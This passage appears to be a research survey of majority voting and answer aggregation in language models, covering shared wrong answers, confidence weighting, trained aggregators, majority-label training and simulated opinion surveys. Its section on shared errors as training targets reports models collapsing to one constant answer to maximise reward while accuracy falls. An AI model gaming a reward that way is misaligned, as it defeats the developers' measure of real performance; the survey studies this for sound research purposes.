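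Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, measured harm differently, by comparing one answer at temperature 0 with a vote over five samples. They tested models with a billion parameters or fewer on mathematics questions. Voting corrected a wrong answer on 4% to 12.5% of the questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 3% to 10.5%. It raised accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. In the eighth, a version of Qwen compressed to save memory fell from 12.5% to 9.5% accuracy on MATH-500.

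In 80% to 90% of the harmful cases, the winning answer had no more than two of the five votes. Such a thin lead is a useful warning sign only if it is much less common across all questions. For the uncompressed Gemma model, thin leads occurred on 47% of all questions, so they did indicate a higher risk. For the compressed Qwen model, they occurred on 84%, so they gave almost no warning. In 42% to 67% of the harmful cases, the correct answer was among the five samples but lost the vote. A later section covers models trained to recover such answers.

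### Why the same wrong answer keeps returning

Separate samples can agree on a wrong answer without influencing each other. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how far a simple preference for one wrong answer explains such agreement. They used Ding's data, in which several participants had asked the same model the same question. For each question, they used the other participants' samples to estimate how often the model gave each wrong answer. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and compared the simulated agreement with the actual agreement.

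The simulated votes reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on wrong answers to GPQA questions and 59% to 78% on AIME. Letting the preference differ from one participant's run to another was enough to account for the rest. In a more controlled experiment with five open models, the simple simulation reproduced nearly all the agreement on both tests. One tempting wrong answer is therefore enough to produce a confident wrong vote. The researchers seem right to call agreement "graded evidence, not certification", though their method does not show why the wrong answer is tempting.

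One possible reason is that models favor familiar names. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) examines multiple-choice questions and measures each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views. Across 22 models, the models tended to give a higher probability to names with more page views, with an average correlation of 0.70. In several collections of questions, the correct option was often less popular than the wrong ones. A model that favors familiar names will make the same mistake repeatedly on such questions, and so will other models with the same tendency.

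Using several models removes only some of the shared errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as each model's own answer tendencies would predict. The pattern was similar for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the overlap with Claude Opus 4.7 could have been due to chance. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time.

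Reasoning before answering has two opposite effects on shared errors. Althoubi studied them with two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can switch its reasoning on or off. The model's internal numbers stay the same, so differences in training can't explain the results. He took eight samples per question on five tests and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

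Here n is the number of wrong samples and n<sub>a</sub> is the number that give the wrong answer a. If six samples are wrong, and four give 1934, one gives 1930 and one gives 1936, then C is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5), or 0.4.

Reasoning made wrong answers coincide more often in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, C rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only questions that the model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, so a change in which questions were hard does not fully explain it. On the mathematics tests, the model also gave far fewer distinct answers when it reasoned.

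But reasoning also left fewer questions on which the spread of wrong answers could decide the vote, since that spread hardly matters when most samples are right. The share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right averaged 37% without reasoning and 14% with it. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning. The reasoning models gained less because they had fewer errors left to remove, so comparing raw gains can wrongly suggest that reasoning ruins voting.

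### Giving confident answers more weight

If wrong answers can win by numbers, one possible repair is to count confident samples more. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, did this by asking the model, after each sample, whether the answer it had just given was correct. The probability it assigned to "correct" became the sample's confidence, c. A softmax then turned the confidences into weights:

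$$w_i = \frac{e^{c_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{c_j/T}}$$

The answer with the largest total weight wins. T works like the temperature used in sampling, so lowering it gives the most confident samples more of the weight. Suppose three samples give 1932 with confidence 0.5 and two give 1934 with confidence 0.9. With T = 0.5, the unscaled weights are about 2.7 and 6.0 per sample, so 1934 wins by 12.1 to 8.2.

Ten weighted samples did as well as about 19 unweighted ones, on average over nine open models and four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reasoning. When both methods used ten samples, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, enough to raise a score of 70% to just under 71%.

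Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confidence distinguishes between right and wrong answers to the *same* question. Taubenfeld and colleagues give the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. If it reports a confidence of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, its confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but all the samples for any one question have equal weight, so the vote doesn't change. In their experiments, the best confidence measure ranked a correct sample above an incorrect one for the same question 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

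Bahuguna found no such ability in Qwen2.5-7B on GPQA. He measured the gap in probability between the model's chosen option and the next most probable one when it answered. Large gaps were somewhat more common among correct samples when he pooled all the questions, but not when he compared samples for the same question. Samples that disagreed with the majority typically had very large gaps too. The preceding reasoning had apparently settled the answer before the model wrote it.

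Althoubi's broader study also had a negative result. He tried seven ways of weighting votes with eight models on five tests, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after allowing for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. In the smaller Qwen3 model, answers with a high probability were more likely to be correct when the model answered without reasoning, but less likely to be correct when it used reasoning.

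These results conflict less than they seem to. A gain of about 1% can show up in an average over many models and thousands of questions but be too small to detect in a single combination. Taubenfeld and colleagues also tuned T for each model on a tenth of their questions, and without this rescaling, the reduction in samples fell from 46% to 32%. But Althoubi's combinations gave fewer promising results than chance alone would produce, so his data show no sign of a hidden benefit. Differences in models and confidence measures may also matter.

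*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller positive result, in which GPT-4.1 nano did better on eight classification tasks when each of 16 votes was weighted according to the model's stated confidence. However, the prompt for the unweighted vote did not ask for confidence, so the different prompt may explain some of the gain. Confidence weighting is worth trying as a way to use fewer samples if the user can test it on questions with known answers. It is unlikely to correct the answer when the model is confidently wrong.

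### The surprisingly popular answer

Another fix is to look for people who know that the majority is wrong. Under the *surprisingly popular* rule, which Prelec and colleagues published in 2017, each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The rule selects the answer that receives more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate the rule with the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg). Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and predict that 95% will say yes. The other 20% know the right answer but realize that Philadelphia is better known, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%, or 92%. Only 80% say yes, so "yes" is less popular than predicted and "no" is more popular. The rule therefore picks "no", although a majority vote would pick "yes".

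The rule depends on a minority who know the truth and foresee the majority's mistake. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found little sign of such a minority among language models. On BoolQ, the rule's accuracy was within about two percentage points of a majority vote for all five models. The models predicted other models' answers well, but this didn't help identify the correct ones. Repeated samples from one model seem especially unsuited to the rule, because a sample that says "no" comes from the same model as the others and reflects no extra knowledge of Harrisburg.

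On the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the surprisingly popular rule's answer was right 80% of the time. The models were usually wrong on those yes-or-no questions, so reversing a majority vote would also have scored well. Reversing the rule isn't a usable method, because it did no better than chance on the other question sets and a user can't know beforehand which kind of question they have.

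### Learning how much to trust each model

The most promising of these repairs combines different models and gives the better ones more weight. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, a paper they revised in May 2026, prove what the best weights are if the models' errors are independent. For a model with accuracy x on questions with K options, the weight is

$$w = \ln\frac{(K-1)\,x}{1-x}$$

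If model A is right 90% of the time on two-option questions and models B and C are each right 60% of the time, A's weight is ln 9, or 2.20, and B and C each have a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41. A therefore correctly outvotes B and C together. When all the voters are equally accurate, their weights are equal and a plain majority vote is best, so the formula doesn't help someone who samples a single model repeatedly.

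Usually nobody knows the accuracies, so Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the models agree over many questions. With two options, the idea comes down to a short calculation:

1. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are x and y and their errors are independent, the agreement rate is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y).
2. Doubling this rate and subtracting 1 gives (2x − 1)(2y − 1).
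3. In the example, A agrees with B on 58% of questions and with C on 58%, while B and C agree on 52%. Step 2 turns these rates into 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04.
4. Multiplying A's two figures and dividing by the third gives 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64, which is (2x − 1)² for model A. So 2x − 1 is 0.8 and x is 0.9.

The calculation recovers A's accuracy without any correct answers to compare with. But it can go badly wrong if B and C share misconceptions. Suppose they are still right 60% of the time but agree with each other on 90% of questions. The calculation would then estimate their accuracy at about 95% and A's at about 59%. We also have to assume that models do no worse than guessing, because two models that are each right 80% of the time agree exactly as often as two that are each right 20% of the time.

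Ai and colleagues also propose an inverse of the surprisingly popular rule. It estimates how much support each answer would have received if the other models had answered differently, and picks the answer whose actual support exceeds this estimate the most. They prove that, under their assumptions, the correct answer's average advantage is largest with the inverse rule, smaller with a majority vote, and smallest with the original rule.

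They tested both methods with four models, one each from the GPT, Qwen, Llama and Phi families. The tasks were to choose the better of two chatbot replies (UltraFeedback), answer four-option knowledge questions (MMLU), and predict which women would drop out of a telephone health programme run by the Indian non-profit ARMMAN.

| Test | Majority vote | Learned weights | Inverse rule | Best single model |
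|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.2% | 73.7% | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| MMLU | 89.3% | 90.4% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| ARMMAN | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Learned weights give small but consistent gains over majority voting. In 16 combinations of stronger and weaker models on the three tests, they beat the majority vote in about 98% of cases. On MMLU, however, the best single model beat every combination, so a user who knows which model is best may do better using it alone.

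The method's learned weights also helped on 13,886 MMLU questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option, but they raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also pooled different models and found no reliable gain, but they did not use a large set of questions to learn which models to trust. Their pooled vote gave each model 25 votes, and their other rules relied on each sample's stated confidence or predictions. Their 335 questions were also too few to detect the one-point gains that Ai and colleagues report.

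The papers also used different questions. On those from Humanity's Last Exam, every model was right less than 30% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. This breaks the assumption behind the learned weights, so the two papers' results apply to different cases. Learned weights can improve on an equal vote when the models are mostly right and don't all make the same mistakes, but they may make the combined answer less accurate when most of the models share the same false belief.

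### What to do with a doubtful vote

A narrow lead is a reason to take more samples or abstain, but even a wide lead doesn't prove that the answer is correct. Agreement is less reliable when the question is hard, the options appear in the same order every time, or a familiar name could be a tempting wrong answer. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, a later version of the paper by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, suggests treating agreement among models as a possible sign that a question needs extra checking. Doing this for every question would waste effort, since models also agree on easy questions that they get right, so it makes more sense when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

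Rewording the question or reordering its options is a useful check that takes little extra compute. A user can draw five samples from each of four versions of the prompt, with the options in a different order each time, instead of 20 from one version, and count the content of the answers rather than the letters. If the winner changes with the order, the original agreement was partly due to the options' positions. An answer that wins in every order may still be a shared misconception.

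Consulting a source adds information that the samples may lack. The town's records can correct a false year that every sample repeats, and a calculator or computer program can correct a repeated arithmetic error. For easier questions, agreement among the samples can help decide which answers to check. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus formed used 60% fewer samples than always drawing 50, without making more errors, which leaves more time and money for checking.

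If no source is available, the user can abstain or let the model abstain. Mirza and colleagues found that the GPT models were more accurate at checking news statements when they could answer "unclear" than when they had to choose "true" or "false". Requiring a minimum level of agreement is a less complete safeguard, because it screens out split votes but not errors that most of the answers share. With an 80% threshold, GPT-4.1 would have answered most of Ding's GPQA questions and been wrong on nearly half of those it answered.

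The remaining option is to show readers more than one answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave 252 people one, two or three passages from an AI assistant about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The participants then answered three questions about what they had read, including which country had the most laureates.

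Readers who saw conflicting passages thought less of the AI's abilities but understood the information better, after the researchers controlled for factors such as how many passages were correct. Several said the conflict made them stop and think. The improvement in understanding was clear with two passages but no longer statistically significant with three, when some readers went with the majority. One was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages".

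The passages also led some people to abandon a correct answer. Among readers who had named the United Kingdom beforehand, 18 of the 19 who saw only wrong passages switched to Germany. When one passage was correct and two were wrong, 11 of 16 still switched. These groups were small and answered a single question, but the results suggest that one dissenting answer only partly protects readers when the wrong answer appears twice. Showing each distinct answer once, with a source where there is one, is probably better than printing several samples and leaving readers to count them.

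## Training a model to combine answers to factual questions

A majority vote counts only final answers, so it discards a correct answer that most samples missed, even if the reasoning behind it is visibly better. Developers can instead give all the samples to a language model and have it write the final answer. They can also train the original model on these combined answers so that its later samples agree more often.

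### AggLM

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to combine solutions to mathematics problems. They called the trained model AggLM. Its prompt contains a problem, eight attempted solutions and a warning that "any, all, or none" of them may be correct. The prompt also includes instructions to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas. AggLM writes a new solution, so it isn't limited to picking one of the eight.

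Training requires problems with known answers, and the researchers used a collection of about 40,000. The original Qwen3-1.7B wrote 128 solutions to each problem, which they divided into 16 sets of eight. Training on one set works as follows:

1. AggLM reads the problem and the eight solutions, and writes eight combined solutions.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
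3. The update makes outputs with an above-average reward more likely and the others less likely.

If all eight outputs get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that set, so the choice of sets matters. Zhao and colleagues call a set hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy otherwise. If trained only on hard sets, AggLM would often get no reward. If most sets were easy, it could do well by copying the most common answer. The final mixture contained all the hard sets and half as many easy ones. On the 2025 AIME competition, this gave an accuracy of 50.0%, compared with 46.1% for training on hard sets only and 46.7% for training on everything. The proportion made little difference, since adding just one easy set for every 20 hard ones gave 48.7%.

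The table shows the results for two years of AIME and two years of the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The last column is the share of sets in which at least one of the eight solutions was right.

| Test | One solution | Majority vote over 8 | Untrained model combines 8 | AggLM combines 8 | Correct answer among the 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
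| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 44.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

Most of the gap between the majority vote and the last column comes from sets in which the correct answer was present but lost the vote. AggLM closed 27% to 57% of that gap. Its gains were largest when the leading answer had few of the eight votes, which is when a correct minority is most likely. When the leading answer had many votes, AggLM did about as well as the majority vote.

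AggLM can also produce the correct answer when every candidate is wrong. In one geometry problem, none of the eight attempts gave the correct answer of 510, but AggLM worked it out, though it wrote in its reasoning that it was "not sure".

Two other baselines used a separate scoring model with up to 72 billion parameters to pick the best solution or to weight the votes. Both usually did worse than a plain majority vote. Training the original model to solve the same problems directly raised its single-solution accuracy on AIME 2025 by only 1.5 percentage points, so extra training data doesn't explain AggLM's advantage. Each test has only 30 problems, so the size of any one gain is uncertain, but AggLM came first on all four tests. It also came first when combining solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-8B, though it beat the majority vote by less than a percentage point on AIME 2024.

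The quality of the candidates still limits the result. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote its solutions without first reasoning at length, a vote over eight of them scored 18.1% on AIME 2024 and AggLM scored 30.0%. A single solution from the same model scored 50.9% when it did reason at length. Improving weak candidates may therefore help more than combining them with a better method.

### Prompting a model to combine its own responses

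The untrained column in the table shows results for the original Qwen3-1.7B with the same combining prompt. This model beat the vote on two tests and lost on the other two. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for this approach. The paper argues that models get far more training in writing answers than in judging them, so it should be easier for a model to write a new answer after reading several attempts than to choose the best one.

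The experiment allowed every method four calls to the model. Prompted self-aggregation used three calls to sample responses and one to combine them, while majority voting sampled four responses and chose the most common answer.

| Model and test | One answer at temperature 0 | Choose the best of 3 | Vote over 4 | Combine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 82.5% | 85.0% | 86.4% | 86.1% |
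| Llama 3 8B, GPQA | 32.1% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, MATH | 76.5% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPQA | 41.1% | 38.4% | 40.4% | 42.2% |

Combining did about as well as voting on easy problems and slightly better on hard ones. Its advantage over choosing was clearest when only one of the three responses was correct. Combining also works on open-ended requests, where there are no matching answers to count. On AlpacaEval, a set of such requests, it raised GPT-4o mini's win rate against a stronger model from 48.0% to 55.9%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

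More responses don't always help a model that hasn't been trained to combine them. Llama 3's accuracy on MATH peaked at five responses and then fell slightly, probably because the longer prompt was harder for it to use. Voting doesn't have this limit, so prompted self-aggregation seems best suited to replacing a vote over only a few responses.

### Overriding the majority only on added evidence

*ARBITER* (Cai, Kulik and Choudhury, 2026) found that asking a model to reconsider the result of a large vote usually makes accuracy worse. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B the competing solutions to 230 contested school-level problems and had it solve each problem again. It was right on 70.9% of them, while a vote over 24 samples was right on 77.0%. Their method therefore keeps the majority answer unless further attempts by the same model favour the runner-up strongly enough.

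ARBITER starts with the same kind of vote over 24 samples. It then collects about 24 *framed* solves, in which the model must first state what the question asks for and which quantities and units are involved. It also collects four *guided* solves, in which the model receives a one-sentence interpretation of the question, taken from one of the competing groups of solutions, and works out the answer again. The score for the runner-up is

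$$\Delta = \ln\frac{b_2+1}{b_1+1} + r_f\ln\frac{f_2+1}{f_1+1} + r_g\ln\frac{g_2+1}{g_1+1}$$

Here b, f and g count the ordinary, framed and guided solves, with subscript 1 for the majority answer and 2 for the runner-up. The weights r are the shares of framed and guided solves that gave either of these two answers, so each kind of solve counts for less when more of its solves gave other answers. ARBITER switches to the runner-up only if Δ is above zero.

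In one example, the majority answer led by 18 to 4 among ordinary samples, but the runner-up led by 13 to 8 among framed solves and by 4 to 0 among guided ones. With both weights set to 1, the three terms are −1.34, 0.44 and 1.61. They sum to 0.72, so ARBITER correctly switches to the runner-up. A simple count of all the solves would have kept the wrong answer, by 26 to 21. The four guided solves decided the result, so the formula can depend heavily on a very small sample.

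Across three models and three mathematics tests, ARBITER overrode the majority answer 168 times. It corrected 78 wrong answers, replaced 35 correct ones with wrong ones, and swapped one wrong answer for another in the remaining 55 cases. The net gain was 43 correct answers out of 6,267 questions, or about 0.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 51.6% to 54.6%. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on the same test.

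The three methods have very different costs:

| Method | Work per question | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AggLM | 8 solutions and 1 combined answer | On problems with known answers |
| Prompted self-aggregation | 3 responses and 1 combined answer | None |
| ARBITER | 24 ordinary, about 24 framed and 4 guided solves | None |

On AIME 2025, each solution took about 10,600 tokens and AggLM's combined answer about 3,200, so combining eight solutions added less than 4% to the tokens generated. AggLM with eight solutions also beat a vote over 16 on three of the four tests. ARBITER more than doubles the number of times the model solves each problem, for a smaller gain. Drawing more ordinary samples would probably not have produced that gain, since a vote over 56 samples did no better than a vote over 24 on GSM8K for any of the three models.

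### Majority answers as training labels

All these methods sample and combine answers again for every question. Training the model on its own combined answers moves this computation to the training stage. Afterwards, a single sample should be more likely to give the answer that would have won a vote.

The simplest version is to fine-tune the model on samples that agree with the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) notes that earlier studies improved models this way, and extends the idea to reinforcement learning, with a new vote as the model changes. *TTRL* (2025) uses the same reward, which is 1 for each sample that matches the majority answer and 0 for the rest. Take the bridge question, where seven samples gave 1932 and three gave 1934. The average reward is 0.7, so the 1932 samples are 0.3 above average and the 1934 samples 0.7 below. The update makes 1932 more likely,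 whether or not it is the right year. (Betz and Richardson's self-training, by contrast, used the model's continuations to remove contradictions between its answers.)

TTRL raised the accuracy of a vote over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, so many of the majority answers must have changed from wrong to right. This could not happen if each question were trained separately, because rewarding the most common answer would only make it more common. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that this reward drives the answer's probability towards 1, even if the answer is wrong.

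Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, suggest why training a model with its majority answers as labels can work even when some are wrong. Each training step uses many questions, and they found that a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it. Correct labels tend to push the model in a common direction, while wrong labels push it in unrelated directions that largely cancel out. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimate that the update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of those questions.

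They tested the idea by corrupting the rewards based on true answers. The update kept its direction when they flipped up to 30% of the rewards at random, but lost it when they flipped the same fraction by a single rule, penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. By the end of a whole training run, however, the model trained on true answers did better on new problems than the one trained on majority labels. Majority labels mainly made single samples more reliable.

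### When a shared error becomes the target

The cancellation fails if wrong labels have something in common, and the previous section gave evidence that a model's errors often do. In the worst case, the model learns to give the same answer to every question, so its samples always agree. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports such a collapse in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. By the last 50 steps of training on majority labels, the model was answering "1" to almost everything. Its average reward had risen from 1.35 to 2.00, while its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, roughly the share of questions whose answer is 1.

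*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a similar case in Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions. When asked how to prepare a sucrose solution, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It earned the full reward because every other sample also ended in 0. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority-vote training in both of these models and in the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. These are all small models from one family, so the results show that collapse can happen but not how common it is in other models.

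A developer can easily spot a model that always gives the same answer, but a plausible mistake that recurs across related questions would be harder to notice because the model's answers would still vary and look sensible. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the share of wrong majority labels rises sharply with question difficulty. Each wrong label makes the same error more common in the next round of samples, and so more likely to win the next vote.

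Drawing more samples cannot solve this, because the vote still settles on the model's most common answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, therefore focus on labels that are doubtful because the vote was split. Their method trains more cautiously on those questions and matched or beat the best rival method in 24 of 30 comparisons. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) goes further by rewarding the leading answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. Neither method detects a wrong answer when a large majority of samples agree on it.

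### Semantic voting for open-ended tasks

Majority labels require answers that a program can match, which rules out translations and summaries. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Voting*, replace exact matching with similarity of meaning. For each text to translate or summarise, their method takes four steps:

1. The model writes 64 responses.
2. A small separate model measures how similar the responses are in meaning, and a program keeps only the largest group of similar ones.
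3. Each remaining response gets a score equal to its average similarity to the others.
4. Training makes the highest-scoring response more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one.

This improved nearly all the combinations of model and task, but by widely varying amounts. On French-to-English translation, the score for overlap with a reference translation rose from 13.6 to 20.3 for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but only from 24.3 to 24.7 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Two other methods, which used the model's own grades or its confidence to choose the training pairs, sometimes raised scores more but sometimes made the model much worse. For instance, training on confidence reduced the larger Llama model's score on German from 20.2 to 0.

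Some models improve even when they train on meaningless rewards, so Jiang and colleagues tried training on reversed pairs, with the least typical response as the preferred one. This nearly always left the model worse than before any training, which suggests that similarity carries information about quality. Building the pairs took between 0.1% and 5% of the time the rival methods needed.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

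Voting settles each question separately. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead looks for a whole set of labels that fit together. The labels are "true" or "false" judgements on claims, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. ICM gives a set of labels the score

$$U = \alpha P - I$$

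P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, and I counts logical contradictions, such as two solutions with different final answers both being labeled correct. α sets the balance between P and I.

The search begins with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and may keep one that lowers it, though this becomes less likely as the search goes on. Each label takes about two to four passes through the model. The developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

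Training on ICM's labels matched training on the true labels for judging mathematical solutions and for recognising common misconceptions. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a *reward model*, which predicts how much a person would approve of a given text. It scored 75.0% on a standard test, against 72.2% for one trained on human labels. A chatbot trained with the ICM reward model won 60% of comparisons with a chatbot trained with the human-label one, though another reward model decided the winners.

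ICM can also collapse, by giving every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. When the researchers removed the check for contradictions, this almost always happened on a task that involved comparing two replies. The check rules out this collapse, but if a model has thoroughly learned a misconception, labels based on it may still fit together very well.

### Why the training does not carry over to subjective questions

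AggLM is rewarded for matching a known answer, but the question of whether the voting age should be 16 has no such answer. If most opinions were "No" and the majority opinion were used as the answer key, the model would get a reward of 1 for "No" and 0 for a statement that represented both sides. It would learn to predict the majority opinion rather than to combine opinions.

Training on majority labels has the same problem, even though it needs no answer key. If 70% of a model's samples oppose letting 16-year-olds vote, training on the majority answer pushes that share towards 100%. Semantic voting discards the smaller groups of responses and then trains the model away from the least typical text that remains. Although unusual translations are often bad, an unusual answer about the voting age may be the only sample that argues for lowering it.

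ICM can label matters of preference, but it recovers only concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When ICM was given pairs of poems and asked which was better, it predicted this reader's choices no better than chance. Even its success on helpfulness was measured against a majority opinion, because the correct label in that test was the one that most of four human raters chose.

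A user can already ask a model to combine several opinions into one text, since prompted self-aggregation needs no reward. Training the model to do this well is harder, because a suitable reward would have to come from the people whose opinions the text combines, for instance from how much each person approves of the result.

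## Choosing whose opinions to combine and what to report

Anyone combining opinions on the voting age must first choose where the opinions come from and what form the result takes. The opinions can come from a model's ordinary samples, from samples in which the model answers as a particular kind of person, from AI representatives of real individuals, or from the individuals themselves.

### Whose views a model's samples reflect

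Repeated samples vary much less than people do, as the first section showed. They can also lean towards some people's views. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, created the OpinionQA collection to measure this. It contains 1,498 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, along with Americans' answers. They compared the probabilities that nine models gave to each option with the shares of respondents who chose it, using the score

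$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{W}{N-1}$$

N is the number of options, and W is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose half the public picks the first of four options and half picks the second, while the model always picks the first. Half the answers must move one step, so W is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.83. A model can therefore score fairly high while never giving an answer that half the public holds.

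All 60 demographic groups in the study had opinions closer to those of the US public as a whole than any of the models did. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's post-trained models leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option.

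Those models are long out of date, but a much newer one has a similar problem. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6-sol to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from Korean surveys. When the prompt didn't describe who was answering, the model's answers differed from the public's by 41 percentage points on average. On six of the questions it chose the same position at least 99% of the time, although no position had more than 70% support among the Koreans surveyed.

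### Asking a model to answer as somebody else

An obvious remedy is to tell the model whom to answer as. Jang and colleagues did this with 640 fictional Koreans:

| Description given to GPT-6-sol | Average gap from the survey |
|---|---|
| None | 41 points |
| A Korean citizen | 39 points |
| Sex, age, education and region | 30 points |
| Full written profile | 31 points |

The full profiles did no better than four basic facts. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the fictional groups differed in the same direction in only 49 and in the opposite direction in 51. These tests used temperature 0, but the average gap was still 31 points at temperature 1.

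The fictional people were also too alike. On the original questionnaire, two fictional people of the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, while real respondents matched in this way 4% to 8% of the time.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a better result. Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 correctly predicted the direction of 79% to 83% of 382 differences between groups in opinion surveys, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. The countries, questions and task were all different. The Claude models gave percentages for whole groups, while GPT-6-sol answered as one person at a time.

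*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares these two tasks on 59 US survey questions about the economy. The table gives the share of answers that would have to change to match the survey, averaged over the general public and six groups.

| Model | Adding up individual answers | Asking for percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, pretrained only | 27.4% | 22.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, post-trained | 42.7% | 18.5% |
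| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested | 14.2% |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 27.1%. Ordinary chatbots are post-trained models, so asking one to estimate the split of opinion is better than having it answer as a hundred different citizens and counting the answers. When the post-trained models answered as individuals, they also made differences between groups about twice as large as they really were. Other models may barely respond to a described identity. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), replacing a person's entire demographic description changed a model's answers by less than 2% of their error.

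Estimated percentages can be misleading too. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) asked three models about the views of particular groups. On 37% of the questions, the option a model gave the highest percentage was not the one it was most likely to choose when it answered for the group.

Cautious percentages can also look accurate by luck. When Liu and colleagues asked an OLMo model for percentages without naming a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match to its estimates among the 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. The model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolian opinion happens to be spread almost evenly across the options. A model's estimate can be a useful first guess, but a survey is much better evidence if one exists.

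### Opinion fuzzing

Assigned perspectives may be more useful for finding arguments than for counting supporters. *Opinion fuzzing* means putting a question to several models, in several wordings and from several perspectives, to see what changes the answers. Here is an invented example with 20 samples in each cell:

| Share answering "Yes" | "Should we lower the voting age to 16?" | "Should 16-year-olds who pay tax have a vote?" |
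|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Model B | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

The models differ by only 5 percentage points, but mentioning tax raises support by 35 points. The tax argument therefore strongly affects these models' answers and belongs in any summary. Repeating the test from the perspective of a teacher, a party organiser and a sixteen-year-old might bring out other arguments.

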